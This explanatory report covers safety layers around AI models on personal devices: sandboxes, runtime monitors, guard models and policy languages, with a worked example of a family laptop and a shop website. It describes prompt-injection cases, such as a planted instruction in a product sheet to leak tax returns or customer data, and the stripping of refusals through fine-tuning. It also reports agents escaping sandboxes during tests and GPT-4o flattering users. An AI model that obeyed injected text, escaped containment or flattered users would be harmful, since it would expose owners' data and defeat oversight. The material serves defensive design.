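# Configurable safe runtime environments for AI models on user devices

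## What is a configurable safe runtime environment, and whom does it protect?

A configurable safe runtime environment is a layer of software that surrounds an AI model on a person's own computer or phone and enforces rules about what the model may write and do. Some designs back this software with special hardware. The rules form a *policy*, and "configurable" means that someone can choose and change them. In general, a runtime environment is everything that loads a model, runs it and connects it to files, networks and tools. A model that runs on hardware the user controls is a *local model*.

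The idea responds to a gap in how companies make AI safe. Firms that serve models from data centres put filters around them, watch for misuse and close offenders' accounts, but none of this applies to downloaded copies. In *Local AI Governance*, a review of the policy problems that local models pose, Sokhansanj (2025) proposed rebuilding some of this protection on the device and leaving the user in charge of it. Other designs use much the same components to constrain the device's owner, which is far harder. The two aims are easy to confuse because the software can look identical.

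### What runs on the device

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called *weights*, that training produces. *Open weights* are weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A separate program, the inference engine (Ollama and llama.cpp are common ones), loads the file into memory and computes a reply piece by piece. This computation, called *inference*, needs no connection to the company that trained the model. OpenAI states on its help page that it receives none of the data people send to copies of its open-weight gpt-oss models they host themselves, unless they choose to share it or use one of its managed hosting partners.

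Memory is usually the tightest constraint on a personal machine. *Quantization* reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight in fewer bits, as few as 3 instead of 16 or 32, but it lowers the model's quality somewhat. A model with 20 billion weights needs about 40 gigabytes at 16 bits, which roughly calls for a workstation, and about 10 at 4 bits, which a good laptop can hold. Some models use only some of their weights for each input, so an engine can keep the most frequently used weights in fast graphics memory and the rest in cheaper ordinary memory.

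Owners can change the model as well as run it. *Fine-tuning* is further training on new examples, which adjusts the weights to suit the owner's purpose. A technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) alters only a small fraction of the parameters, so a single consumer graphics card can be enough.

A local assistant has more parts than the model. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes a personal AI system for people's own machines. Its sample configuration for a Mac Mini with 24 gigabytes of memory includes a Gemma model of about four billion parameters, Ollama to serve it, a small database for storage, and tools for calculation and web search. Inference and the assistant's memory stay on the machine, but data can leave it when a tool calls an outside service or when the owner enables an optional cloud model that helps tune the system. Even a private assistant therefore has several points at which a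 rule could apply: when the model calls a tool, when a tool accesses a file, and when a tool connects to the network.

### Which safeguards the download leaves behind

Cloud providers use several protections together. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards so that one failure does less damage. Even so, sophisticated attackers in tests got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts.

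Most of these layers are separate programs and procedures on the provider's side. Sokhansanj lists hidden system prompts (instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text), content filters, continuous monitoring of usage, regular audits and immediate updates when someone finds a weakness. The weights file contains none of them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such tools very valuable to release but note that users can trivially disable them. The filter runs on the user's machine, and whoever controls that machine can delete the line of code that calls it.

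The provider also loses the ability to withdraw a model once it releases the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the cloud model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* acknowledges that the company can't add mitigations or revoke access after the weights are released. OpenAI also can't check who is using the model, because users don't need an account to run it.

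The model file carries the effects of training, including learned refusals of certain requests. Further training can remove those refusals from any open-weight model, given enough data and effort.

A user who never alters the model's weights keeps part of this protection. In May 2025 Sokhansanj tried two prompts on several cloud models and on local ones running on a MacBook Pro. When he asked for a post falsely claiming that the date of the US presidential election had moved, the local models generally complied. The cloud services refused, except for the French company Mistral's chatbot, which wrote the American post but declined to do the same for French elections. When he asked for a post urging violent revolution in China, the local models mostly refused too, except for a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3 that someone had deliberately modified to remove its refusals. Two prompts are weak evidence,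 and he offers them only as an illustration, but the results fit the mechanism in which trained refusals partly survive the download and the safeguards around the model are lost.

How much this loss matters depends on the user. A lawyer or a clinic may choose a local model because client or patient data must not leave the building, and would gladly keep the filters if the model came with them. Someone who wants help writing malware is glad the filters are gone. Safety software that the user can switch off may help the clinic a lot, but it will not stop the malware writer.

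### The proposal for ethical runtime environments

The phrase "configurable safe runtime environments" comes from the abstract of *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), the June preprint of the same work. In the body, both versions call them "ethical runtime environments", which are optional safety layers that users can "configure, modify, or disable". Sokhansanj argues that mandatory restrictions would undermine the benefits of local AI, above all privacy and autonomy, and he wants adoption to come from community norms and incentives.

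The proposal builds on two existing security techniques. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach; operating systems already use sandboxes to contain malware. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or alter. Software and hardware constraints limit what TEEs can do for AI on personal devices, so the TEE seems to be more an inspiration for the proposal than a component of it.

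The key feature is personal safety boundaries, Sokhansanj's term for constraints that users define for themselves. A therapist might block content that could harm vulnerable patients. Parents could set limits on how an AI model talks with their children. Researchers whose work is dual-use (it could be used for harm as well as good) could turn on audit logs and monitor the model's outputs. Three mechanisms put these choices into effect.

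One feature is an integrity check against tampered models. Attackers have replaced legitimate models with malicious ones on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights. The check should catch such a swap while leaving owners free to modify their own models. The article does not specify how, but an obvious way is for the runtime to compute a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash that identifies exactly which code and configuration (here, which weights) it has loaded, and compare it with a value the owner approved earlier. After fine-tuning, the owner approves the new value. This would catch a file changed after approval, but not a model that was already malicious when the owner first approved it.

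The governor is a sandboxed program that shuts the model down when it operates outside the boundaries, unless the user expressly permits it to continue. It needs a *runtime monitor*, a component that inspects a model's inputs, outputs or actions as they occur and can block them. The governor's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the monitor recognises violations. According to the article's conclusion, the difficulty of reliably detecting harmful content limits all its technical proposals.

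The remaining components are modular filters that users add according to context, for example to protect medical privacy, uphold academic integrity or follow a profession's code of ethics.

Unlike the preprint, the July article has a paragraph on obstacles. Safety layers use memory and processor time, which may discourage people from using them with demanding models, so Sokhansanj calls for lean implementations. Users will also resist tools that are unintuitive or need technical skill. He proposes starting with lightweight open-source prototypes that plug into desktop inference engines or browser-based tools. The conclusion mentions attackers' evolving methods as a further limit. The article presents a design but no prototype, and it reports no measurements of overhead, how many violations a governor would catch, or how often it would interrupt harmless work. Sokhansanj fairly describes his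 proposals as a conceptual starting point.

Others have since built tools that resemble parts of the design. The harness in *Enmo Safety* (2026) is a modular filter of about 200 lines of Python that makes no network calls. It matches text patterns to give each prompt a risk score from 0 to 4, and when the score reaches a threshold, it replaces step-by-step answers with a short refusal and a safe alternative. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes something closer to the governor, for agents (models that act through tools) on a developer's own machine. It intercepts each action before it reaches the machine, checks it against a written policy, asks a human to approve sensitive operations, and keeps a log that exposes later tampering. OpenAI offers an open-weight *guard model*, a second AI model that classifies text or actions as allowed or forbidden, using a policy the user writes in ordinary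 language. Its smaller version has 21 billion parameters, about five times as many as the entire assistant in the Mac Mini example, so the concern about overhead is reasonable.

The design has two problems. The first is that it doesn't specify which person counts as the "user". The governor stops the model until the user gives permission, but in the parent's case the person at the keyboard is the child, who will presumably click "allow". Permission has to come from whoever set the boundary, so the runtime must be able to distinguish that person from the one at the keyboard.

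The other concerns the incentive. Sokhansanj pairs runtime boundaries with a legal *safe harbor*, which shields developers and users from liability if they take precautions. He wants those precautions to be verifiable, but a court or an insurer can verify little if the user can silently disable the layer. An audit log has the same weakness if the researcher who keeps it can also rewrite it. To qualify for the safe harbor, the user would need a way to show an outsider that the layer was running, and the proposal does not include one.

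### The parties and the three arrangements

Both difficulties come from treating several people as one "user". Six parties have a stake in what a local model does, and a family laptop with a local assistant illustrates all six.

| Party | On the family laptop | Power over the runtime environment |
|---|---|---|
| Device owner | A mother who holds the administrator password | Can install, change or remove any software |
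| Other users | Her teenage son, on a restricted account | Can use what she permits, and look for ways around it |
| Model provider | The company that published the weights | Shaped the training; has no control after the download |
| Device maker | The manufacturers of the laptop, its processor and its operating system | Decide which hardware protections exist and which software the machine trusts |
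| Outside verifier | The son's school | Can ask for evidence, and accept or reject it |
| Third parties | A classmate whom the son might harass with the assistant's help | None |

Under an *owner-set policy*, the mother chooses the rules and can change them or switch them off. Sokhansanj's proposal is of this kind. She might keep the assistant in a sandbox that cannot open the folder with the tax returns, block instructions for self-harm, and require her own password before the assistant sends a message. Such a policy can protect her against a doctored model and against the assistant's mistakes. It protects her son about as well as the operating system separates his account from hers, and that protection is lost if he learns her password. Even without the password, he could run a different model in a program the rules don't cover, unless the laptop also restricts what he may run. The classmate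 is protected only by whatever rules the mother thinks to set.

A *proven policy* is one that the owner accepts and whose enforcement she demonstrates to someone else. Suppose the school permits homework help from an assistant only if a filter stops it from writing whole essays. Some teachers would take the mother's word that the filter is on, but a school could also ask for *remote attestation*, in which a device sends a distant party signed evidence of what it has loaded. The mother can still turn the filter off, but then she cannot produce fresh evidence that it is on. The school has to rely on the *trusted computing base*, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold, and much of that comes from the device maker. The school also learns only about the runtime that the evidence describes, so the laptop's evidence would not show whether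 the boy wrote his essay with another model on his phone.

An *imposed policy* has to hold even against the device's owner. A legislature or the model's provider might want every copy of the assistant to refuse to write ransomware, whatever the mother prefers. She is now the potential attacker, with the administrator password, physical access to the machine and unlimited time. If the weights are open, she can avoid the policy by loading the same file into an engine that has no rules. Whoever imposes the policy therefore has to take away one of her options. The provider could distribute the weights only in encrypted form and hand over the decryption key only after checking the device's attestation, which is called *key release*. The weights would then no longer be open, but open copies of other models would still circulate. Alternatively, the device maker could build a laptop that refuses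 to run unapproved models. That would cover open copies too, on that laptop, but the mother would no longer decide what her own computer runs.

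## How does a sandbox limit what a model can do on a personal computer?

An operating system can enforce the mother's rule about the tax returns without interpreting anything the assistant writes. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which can refuse it. A sandbox sets in advance which of a particular program's requests the kernel will grant. The amount of protection depends largely on which program the owner puts in the sandbox.

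### The inference program and the agent

The inference engine needs only the weights file, memory, usually the graphics card, and a way to exchange text with the chat program. The owner can therefore block its access to everything else, including the internet and her documents, with almost no loss of function. The sandbox then limits the damage from a bug in the engine or from a malicious model file. Some older formats for weights can contain code that runs when the engine loads them. The weak spot is probably the graphics driver, which is large, privileged software that the engine has to use.

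In an agent, a program often called a *harness* carries out the commands the model writes. The harness and the commands it starts need their own sandbox, because confining the engine that runs the model doesn't restrict what happens to its output. Suppose the owner seals the engine in a container but runs the harness with her full permissions. If the model writes a command that deletes her photographs, the command leaves the container as ordinary text and the harness executes it.

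A sandbox for an agent is harder to design, because the agent needs some access to the computer to be useful. The sandbox also has to cope with *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or a file and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The best-documented sandboxes of this kind are those for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their models usually run in the cloud, while the commands run on the user's machine. The sandbox restricts the commands, so it would work the same way with a local model.

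### How an operating system confines a process

A *process* is a running program, and it normally has all the rights of the person who started it. A sandbox starts the agent's command with fewer rights, and the operating system applies the same limits to every process that command launches, so a confined script can't get around the rules by calling another program. Sandboxes rely mainly on four mechanisms, usually in combination.

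The oldest method is file permissions, which list the identities that may read or change each file or folder. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the OpenAI engineer Wiesen, explains how Codex uses these lists. Codex creates an identity that belongs to no person and gives it write access to the project folder. It then runs each command under a special token, the object in which Windows records what a process may do. With this token, Windows allows a write only if both the user account and at least one identity on the sandbox's short list have permission. A command therefore can't overwrite a tax return outside the project folder, because the user has permission to change it but no identity on the sandbox's list does.

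A sandbox can also restrict *system calls*, the requests a process makes to the kernel for files and other resources. There are hundreds of kinds, and most programs use only a fraction of them. On Linux, a filter called seccomp makes the kernel reject the rest, including calls that could give the process more privileges. This also leaves fewer kernel bugs that an attacker could exploit.

*Namespaces*, another Linux feature, give a process its own view of the system. The process can't see or open folders that the sandbox leaves out of this view. A process in a separate network namespace has no connection to the outside. Claude Code and Codex use a small tool called bubblewrap to set up these views. On macOS, they use Apple's Seatbelt, which checks a process's requests against a list of rules.

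Many agents need some network access, if only to download a software package. The sandbox can leave open a single route to a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. The proxy checks the name of each requested site against an *allowlist* of approved sites and blocks requests to any others.

The proxy is only useful if the process has no other way to reach the network. Wiesen's first Windows version set variables that pointed networked tools to a dead address. He calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. OpenAI rebuilt the sandbox so that commands run as a separate Windows user whose outbound traffic the firewall blocks, but someone with administrator rights has to approve the setup.

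Forcing network traffic through a proxy also breaks some legitimate programs. Anthropic lists plain ssh (a tool for logging in to other computers) and most database drivers among the programs that can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an approved host, because they ignore the proxy settings. By default, the proxy checks the site name that a program supplies but doesn't look inside the encrypted traffic, so hostile code could name an approved site and reach a different one.

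File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys without network limits, and that without file limits it could alter files on the machine in ways that let it escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### Processes, containers, virtual machines and WebAssembly

A sandbox built from these mechanisms still shares the host's kernel, so one serious kernel bug can defeat it. Other kinds of isolation share less with the host but have drawbacks.

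| Type | What it shares with the host | Overhead | Trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and usually the user's real files and tools | Very low | The host kernel and the sandbox's rules |
| Container | The kernel, but not the file system, unless the user connects folders | Low, plus disk space for a separate set of system files | The host kernel and the container software |
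| Virtual machine | The hardware, divided up by a program called a hypervisor | Highest: a second operating system takes up memory and time to start | The hypervisor and the virtual devices it provides |
| WebAssembly | Only the functions that the host program hands over | Quick to start, but often slower than ordinary code | The WebAssembly runtime, those functions, and the host system beneath |

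WebAssembly is a portable code format that began in web browsers. A WebAssembly module runs in its own block of memory and can access anything outside it only through functions that the host program supplies. This works well for a small component such as a content filter, but poorly for a coding agent that needs to run Git, Python and other programs on the machine, because someone would first have to recompile each program for WebAssembly.

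Virtual machines have a similar drawback. Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, and found that it provided much stronger isolation. He rejected it because Codex has to work with the user's actual files and tools, and because Windows Home doesn't include it. A user could share a project folder with the virtual machine, but the agent could then damage that folder as easily as before, and the virtual machine would protect only the files that weren't shared.

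Containers are a middle option that people tend to overrate. Anthropic warns that giving a container access to the control socket of Docker, the most common container software, in effect gives it access to the whole machine. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, adds further kernel restrictions beneath the container. NVIDIA notes that on a Mac the container software runs inside a Linux virtual machine, so the restrictions apply inside that virtual machine.

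Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) proposes *micro-VMs*, which are lightweight virtual machines, for riskier work. Microsoft justifies them by citing research in which language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to contain them. A process sandbox is still a reasonable choice for an assistant that edits family documents, but the more capable the model, the stronger the reason to use a micro-VM's separate kernel.

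### How shipping products set the limits

The table compares four products that confine agents on users' machines. The newest is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* dates its general release to 7 October 2026. Developers build on MXC and write the permissions, which Windows enforces. The other three products expose their limits more directly to the person using the agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the limits for Codex.

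| Product | Limits before any changes | What people can configure | When the agent needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Sandbox off. Once on, commands can write to the project and temporary folders, read nearly everything, and reach no website without approval | Folders, websites, credentials to hide, commands to exempt | It asks about a new website, and may try a blocked command again outside the sandbox |
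| OpenAI's Codex | Sandbox on. Commands can write to the project and temporary folders and have no network | Folders, websites, when to ask for approval, or full access | It asks the user, or a reviewing AI agent if the user prefers |
| NVIDIA's OpenShell | Common working folders, without the folders that hold credentials; only approved destinations | One policy file for folders, destinations and process rights | The user can change network rules while it runs, but file rules only in a new sandbox |
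| Microsoft's MXC | Each agent's developer sets them | The developer chooses the type of isolation, files and network access | MXC blocks the action, blocks and records it, or only records it |

Some sandboxes restrict file reading less than a newcomer might expect. Wiesen writes that Codex can read almost anywhere on the machine by default. Claude Code's sandbox also leaves credential files readable until the user lists the ones to block, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list. The company's 2025 announcement promised that a hijacked Claude Code couldn't steal the user's SSH keys (the private keys for logging in to other computers), but in the default setup that protection depends on the network limit, which weakens with each website the user approves. By contrast, the standard policy for NVIDIA's OpenShell leaves credential folders out of what the model can read.

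Claude Code has an option to give commands a placeholder instead of a real password or access token. A proxy inserts the real value only in requests to hosts that the user has chosen, so a malicious script that reads the placeholder can't use it with other hosts.

Sandboxes also differ in which of an agent's actions they cover, which a list of settings often doesn't show. Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands the model runs. The agent's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local connectors to other software run with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends running the entire program inside its sandbox runtime or a container if the user wants one boundary around everything. Codex's sandbox likewise doesn't cover app connectors or browser control, which have other safeguards.

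The two coding agents also respond differently when the sandbox can't work. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs its commands without the sandbox, though a setting makes it stop instead. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command when the system can't enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Refusing is safer for users who assume the sandbox is on and never check.

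I expect these systems to be weakest when handling requests for more access, because the boundary then depends on somebody's judgement.

When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it with the sandbox switched off for that command. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt first. In automatic mode, a second model decides whether to allow the retry, and in the most permissive mode the command runs without review. Users can easily overlook that a rule they wrote to approve a type of command also approves the retry outside the sandbox. A strict setting disables these retries.

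Codex can use a reviewing agent to check requests, but only for actions that already need approval. The agent looks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. It rejects anything it rates as a critical risk, and if the review fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead. Like runtime monitors, such reviewing agents judge individual actions and can make the same kinds of mistakes.

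Agents built on MXC handle the conversation with the user themselves. MXC's three modes mainly help developers find the right permissions. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, one mode blocks forbidden operations, another blocks and records them, and the third allows and records them. A developer can run an agent in the third mode, see which files it uses, and then write tighter rules. MXC provides no protection while an agent runs in that mode, although the system's other defences still apply.

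It is too early to say how well MXC enforces its limits. During the preview, Microsoft warned that some generated policies were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The company promised to fix the known cases before a wider release. Origin read the preview's source code and documented how the isolation works, but did not test its effectiveness. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that controls to let a company's administrators set their own limits are still to come.

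These products share much of their underlying technology. MXC's process containers use bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, as do Claude Code and Codex. On Windows, MXC's containers build on AppContainer, a native sandbox that Wiesen had rejected as too narrow for a coding agent. Codex and OpenShell now support MXC. A flaw in one of these shared mechanisms could therefore affect several products.

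Published measurements of sandboxing are scarce. Anthropic found that it cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but doesn't describe how it counted them. The figure measures convenience rather than attacks stopped, though it may still matter for safety, because people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Makers mostly describe speed in words rather than numbers. Microsoft calls process isolation fast and lightweight, while Wiesen reports that changing the permissions on a large project folder can be slow.

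### A policy for one folder and one website

Suppose the mother runs a small online shop and wants Codex to maintain its website. The agent may edit the folder `shop-site` and connect to the server that hosts the site. In the format of Codex's permission profiles, which are still in beta, her policy could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

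[permissions.shop.workspace_roots]
"~/shop-site" = true

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "deny"
":slash_tmp" = "deny"

[permissions.shop.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.shop.network.domains]
"upload.example.com" = "allow"
```

The profile starts from Codex's standard workspace rules, which make the project folder writable. It then blocks access to the temporary folders and the rest of the disk, except for the system files that common tools need. The last line names the only permitted website. She starts Codex inside `shop-site` because the folder where a session starts also counts as part of the workspace.

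Suppose a user asks the agent to raise the price of a lamp. A command requests write access to the price page, and the kernel allows it because the page is in the permitted folder. An upload tool then requests a connection to `upload.example.com`, and the proxy forwards the page because that name is on its list of allowed sites. Both actions are within the sandbox's limits, so the user sees no prompt.

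Next she saves a supplier's product sheet in the folder. Someone has hidden an instruction in it to collect financial documents and send them to another address. The model follows the instruction and runs a command to open last year's tax return, but the kernel blocks it. If the agent had obtained the document some other way, the proxy would have blocked it from sending the document to that address. Codex may now ask her to approve wider access, and if she does, the model could open the tax return.

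A more effective instruction would tell the agent to publish `orders.csv`, a list of customers' names and addresses that she keeps in the same folder. Her sandbox configuration lets the agent read the file and upload to the site, so the kernel and the proxy would allow both steps, and the customers' data would end up on the public web.

The agent could also do harm without network access. It might add a harmful line to the script that builds the user's website. If the user runs that script from an ordinary terminal a week later, the added line runs with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI warns that other tools can execute a changed script outside the original sandbox.

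Once she thinks of these cases, she can tighten the policy to block every `.csv` file or move the orders elsewhere, and she can read each changed script before running it. But the agent may need the order list to work out which lamps sell, and then no file rule can allow the use she wants while blocking the one she fears. Users also loosen policies as problems come up. Software installations fail with the network off, according to a warning to students in a UT Austin course, so users have a recurring reason to open one more connection.

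### Content and the owner

The kernel and the proxy allow or block actions based on path, type of request and hostname, so they cannot distinguish uploading a price list from uploading a customer list. They also cannot filter text that is only shown on the screen, because an assistant that encourages a teenager to harm himself makes the same system calls as one that explains a recipe. Enforcing rules about content therefore requires a runtime monitor.

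The sandbox also doesn't restrict the person who controls the machine. That person can use one command-line option to start Codex with no sandbox and no approval prompts. Companies can remove this option for their employees because they administer the laptops. OpenAI does so for its own staff, who may run Codex only in its read-only or workspace mode. Even then, the restriction applies to the agent more than to the employee. Under Claude Code's managed settings, for example, a developer can still type a command that runs outside the sandbox, as in any other terminal.

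On the family laptop, the mother could probably use similar settings to enforce her policy on her son's agent. But she can unlock any setting she locks, so a policy that she must not be able to undo needs hardware protection that her operating system can't override.

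## How does a runtime monitor decide what a model may say or do?

Unlike a sandbox, a runtime monitor can apply rules about content because it inspects each tool call, including its arguments, before the call runs, or the model's text before the user sees it. Some monitors apply fixed rules to tool calls, and others use a guard model to classify text.

### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every action before it happens is older than the personal computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's need to let people with different security clearances share one machine, when some of them might be hostile and all of them could run their own programs. Anderson's panel recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks each attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

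The panel set three requirements for the monitor: nobody can tamper with it, the system invokes it every time, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson used a Honeywell operating system, GCOS III, as an example of a system that failed to meet them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it did work on the program's behalf. The operating system itself couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify.

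Monitors for AI run into the same three problems. A monitor attached only to Claude Code's shell commands would miss actions the agent takes through its file tools and connectors. If the rules sit in a folder the agent can write to, the agent can change them. Guard models have the most trouble with the third requirement, that a monitor be small enough to check. A person can read a rule checker of a few hundred lines, but nobody can check the billions of weights that determine a guard model's verdicts, however well it scores on tests. A sensible design therefore makes the monitor a small ordinary program that consults the guard model and blocks the action if the guard model doesn't answer.

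"Tamper-proof" here means proof against the model and the programs it starts. The owner can still uninstall the monitor.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor can enforce only *safety properties* if it watches a program step by step and can intervene only by halting it. A safety property is a rule that some particular bad thing never happens. Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation. The monitor must therefore halt the program just before the step that breaks the rule.

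Schneider's example of an enforceable policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second state it halts the program at any attempt to send. The monitor can't enforce a policy that a customer who has paid will get the service. The seller might still deliver at any later moment, so no step ever proves a violation, and halting the seller would prevent delivery.

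The theorem also rules out enforcing an exact policy against leaks. Whether a message reveals something about a file depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and a monitor can observe only the current run. Designers have to enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending after reading. Under that ban, the shop's agent could no longer upload the new price page after opening `orders.csv` to find out which lamps sell.

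Monitors that can change what a program does have more power. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that suppress a program's actions and insert others. Take the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually write an audit entry. A monitor that can only halt is useless here, because the entry might still come. An editing monitor can hold back the program's actions, let the program believe they succeeded, and release them once the entry appears. Ligatti and colleagues proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some policies that aren't safety properties. ("Reasonable" excludes rules that a computer can't check and rules that even an idle program would break.)

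The proof assumes that the monitor can hold an action back, but it can't hold back an email until it has seen the reply. The same problem arises with chat programs, which usually show a reply word by word as the model writes it. If the monitor waits for the whole reply, it can withhold all of it, but the user sees nothing until then. If it checks the words as they appear, it can only cut off the rest, and the teenager may already have read the harmful part.

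### Fixed rules over tool calls

An agent acts through tool calls, and a tool call has a regular form: the name of a tool and a list of arguments. A short program can check that form without interpreting any prose. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for such checks. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to test and the response. The shop owner might write:

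```
rule @inspect_upload
trigger Upload
check
    contains_customer_data
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before each upload, the monitor tests the condition and, if it holds, asks the user whether to proceed. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider its plan. The rule looks simple because it leaves the hard part to `contains_customer_data`, a function that somebody has to write. If the function only checks for the name `orders.csv`, the agent can copy the addresses into a file called `news.html` and upload that. The trigger can also miss cases. Schneider warned that a rule against sending works only if its author has found every way the program can send.

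Wang and colleagues tested the language on agents that write code, handle household objects and drive cars. The code test gave an agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The published counts add up to 422 attempts to run a program, of which the rules flagged 333. In two categories, the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged about 91% of attempts. On review, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. In the household test, completion of hazardous tasks fell to zero in all ten categories, while completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the conditions took under 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average.

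These are good results, but the researchers wrote the code rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, and a family doesn't get such a list in advance. In a more relevant test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a tenth of the examples, and those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some rules followed the examples too closely, such as one that protected the configuration files o1 had seen but missed similar ones. Others were too broad, such as one that banned pouring liquids altogether, which also stopped the robot from watering a plant.

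The right permissions also depend on the task. Sending email is fine when the user asks for an email but suspicious when she asks for a summary of her inbox. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model is given only the user's request and the list of tools, so hidden instructions cannot influence this first version. Progent blocks every tool call that no rule allows.

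The agent often needs more permissions as it learns what the task involves. Suppose the user asks it to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy-writing model proposes adding those tools. Progent then compares the two policies with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the old one didn't. Any other change, including this one, needs approval. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the policy-writing model may follow it and propose adding `send_email`, but the approver would still have to allow the change.

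AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Without Progent, 39.9% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was running. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it, and the agents remained about as useful. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with a simulated user who approved every expansion, so the approval step blocked no attacks and the low figures reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. With the first policy alone and no updates, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a real user could plausibly read each request.

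Progent's designers acknowledge that it can't stop an attacker who persuades the agent to buy his product instead of other permitted ones, and that it doesn't check text that the agent only displays. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hand-written policies remain error-prone and that malicious tool results could cause the update mechanism to loosen the rules. That loosening is a risk mainly when the approver accepts every request.

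CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tracks data as well as tool calls. One model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any outside content. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts values from them. The interpreter that runs the program labels each value with its origin and checks the labels before every tool call. These labels could block uploads of anything derived from `orders.csv` while still allowing the price page, which the ban on sending after reading could not do. The researchers reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Someone still has to decide whether a list of best-selling lamps, which also derives from the orders, may go on the website.

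### Guard models

These rules cannot be used to assess a conversation. A reply that coaches a teenager through a dangerous stunt involves no tool call, so the monitor has to classify the reply's text.

Many guard models come with a built-in list of harms. Meta and Google trained Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on their own definitions of "unsafe", though a user can adapt these to some extent in the prompt. OpenAI instead trained its open-weight guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, to apply whatever written policy accompanies the text. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and ROOST, which develops open-source tools for online safety, recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few borderline examples. The model reasons through the policy and returns a label, with a short justification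 if the policy requires one.

OpenAI has published ready-made policies for teenagers. The policy on dangerous activities lets an assistant explain why the "Benadryl Challenge", which involves taking too much of an allergy medicine, is harmful, but doesn't let it urge anyone to try the challenge because it's trending. This approach can distinguish between replies that a filter for the word "Benadryl" would treat the same way.

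The flexibility reduces accuracy and speed. ROOST and OpenAI expect a conventional classifier trained on thousands of examples to do better at its particular task, answer faster and cost less to run. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) seem to work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Each additional policy in the prompt lowers accuracy by a small but meaningful amount, so a parent who adds every rule she can think of may end up with a worse filter.

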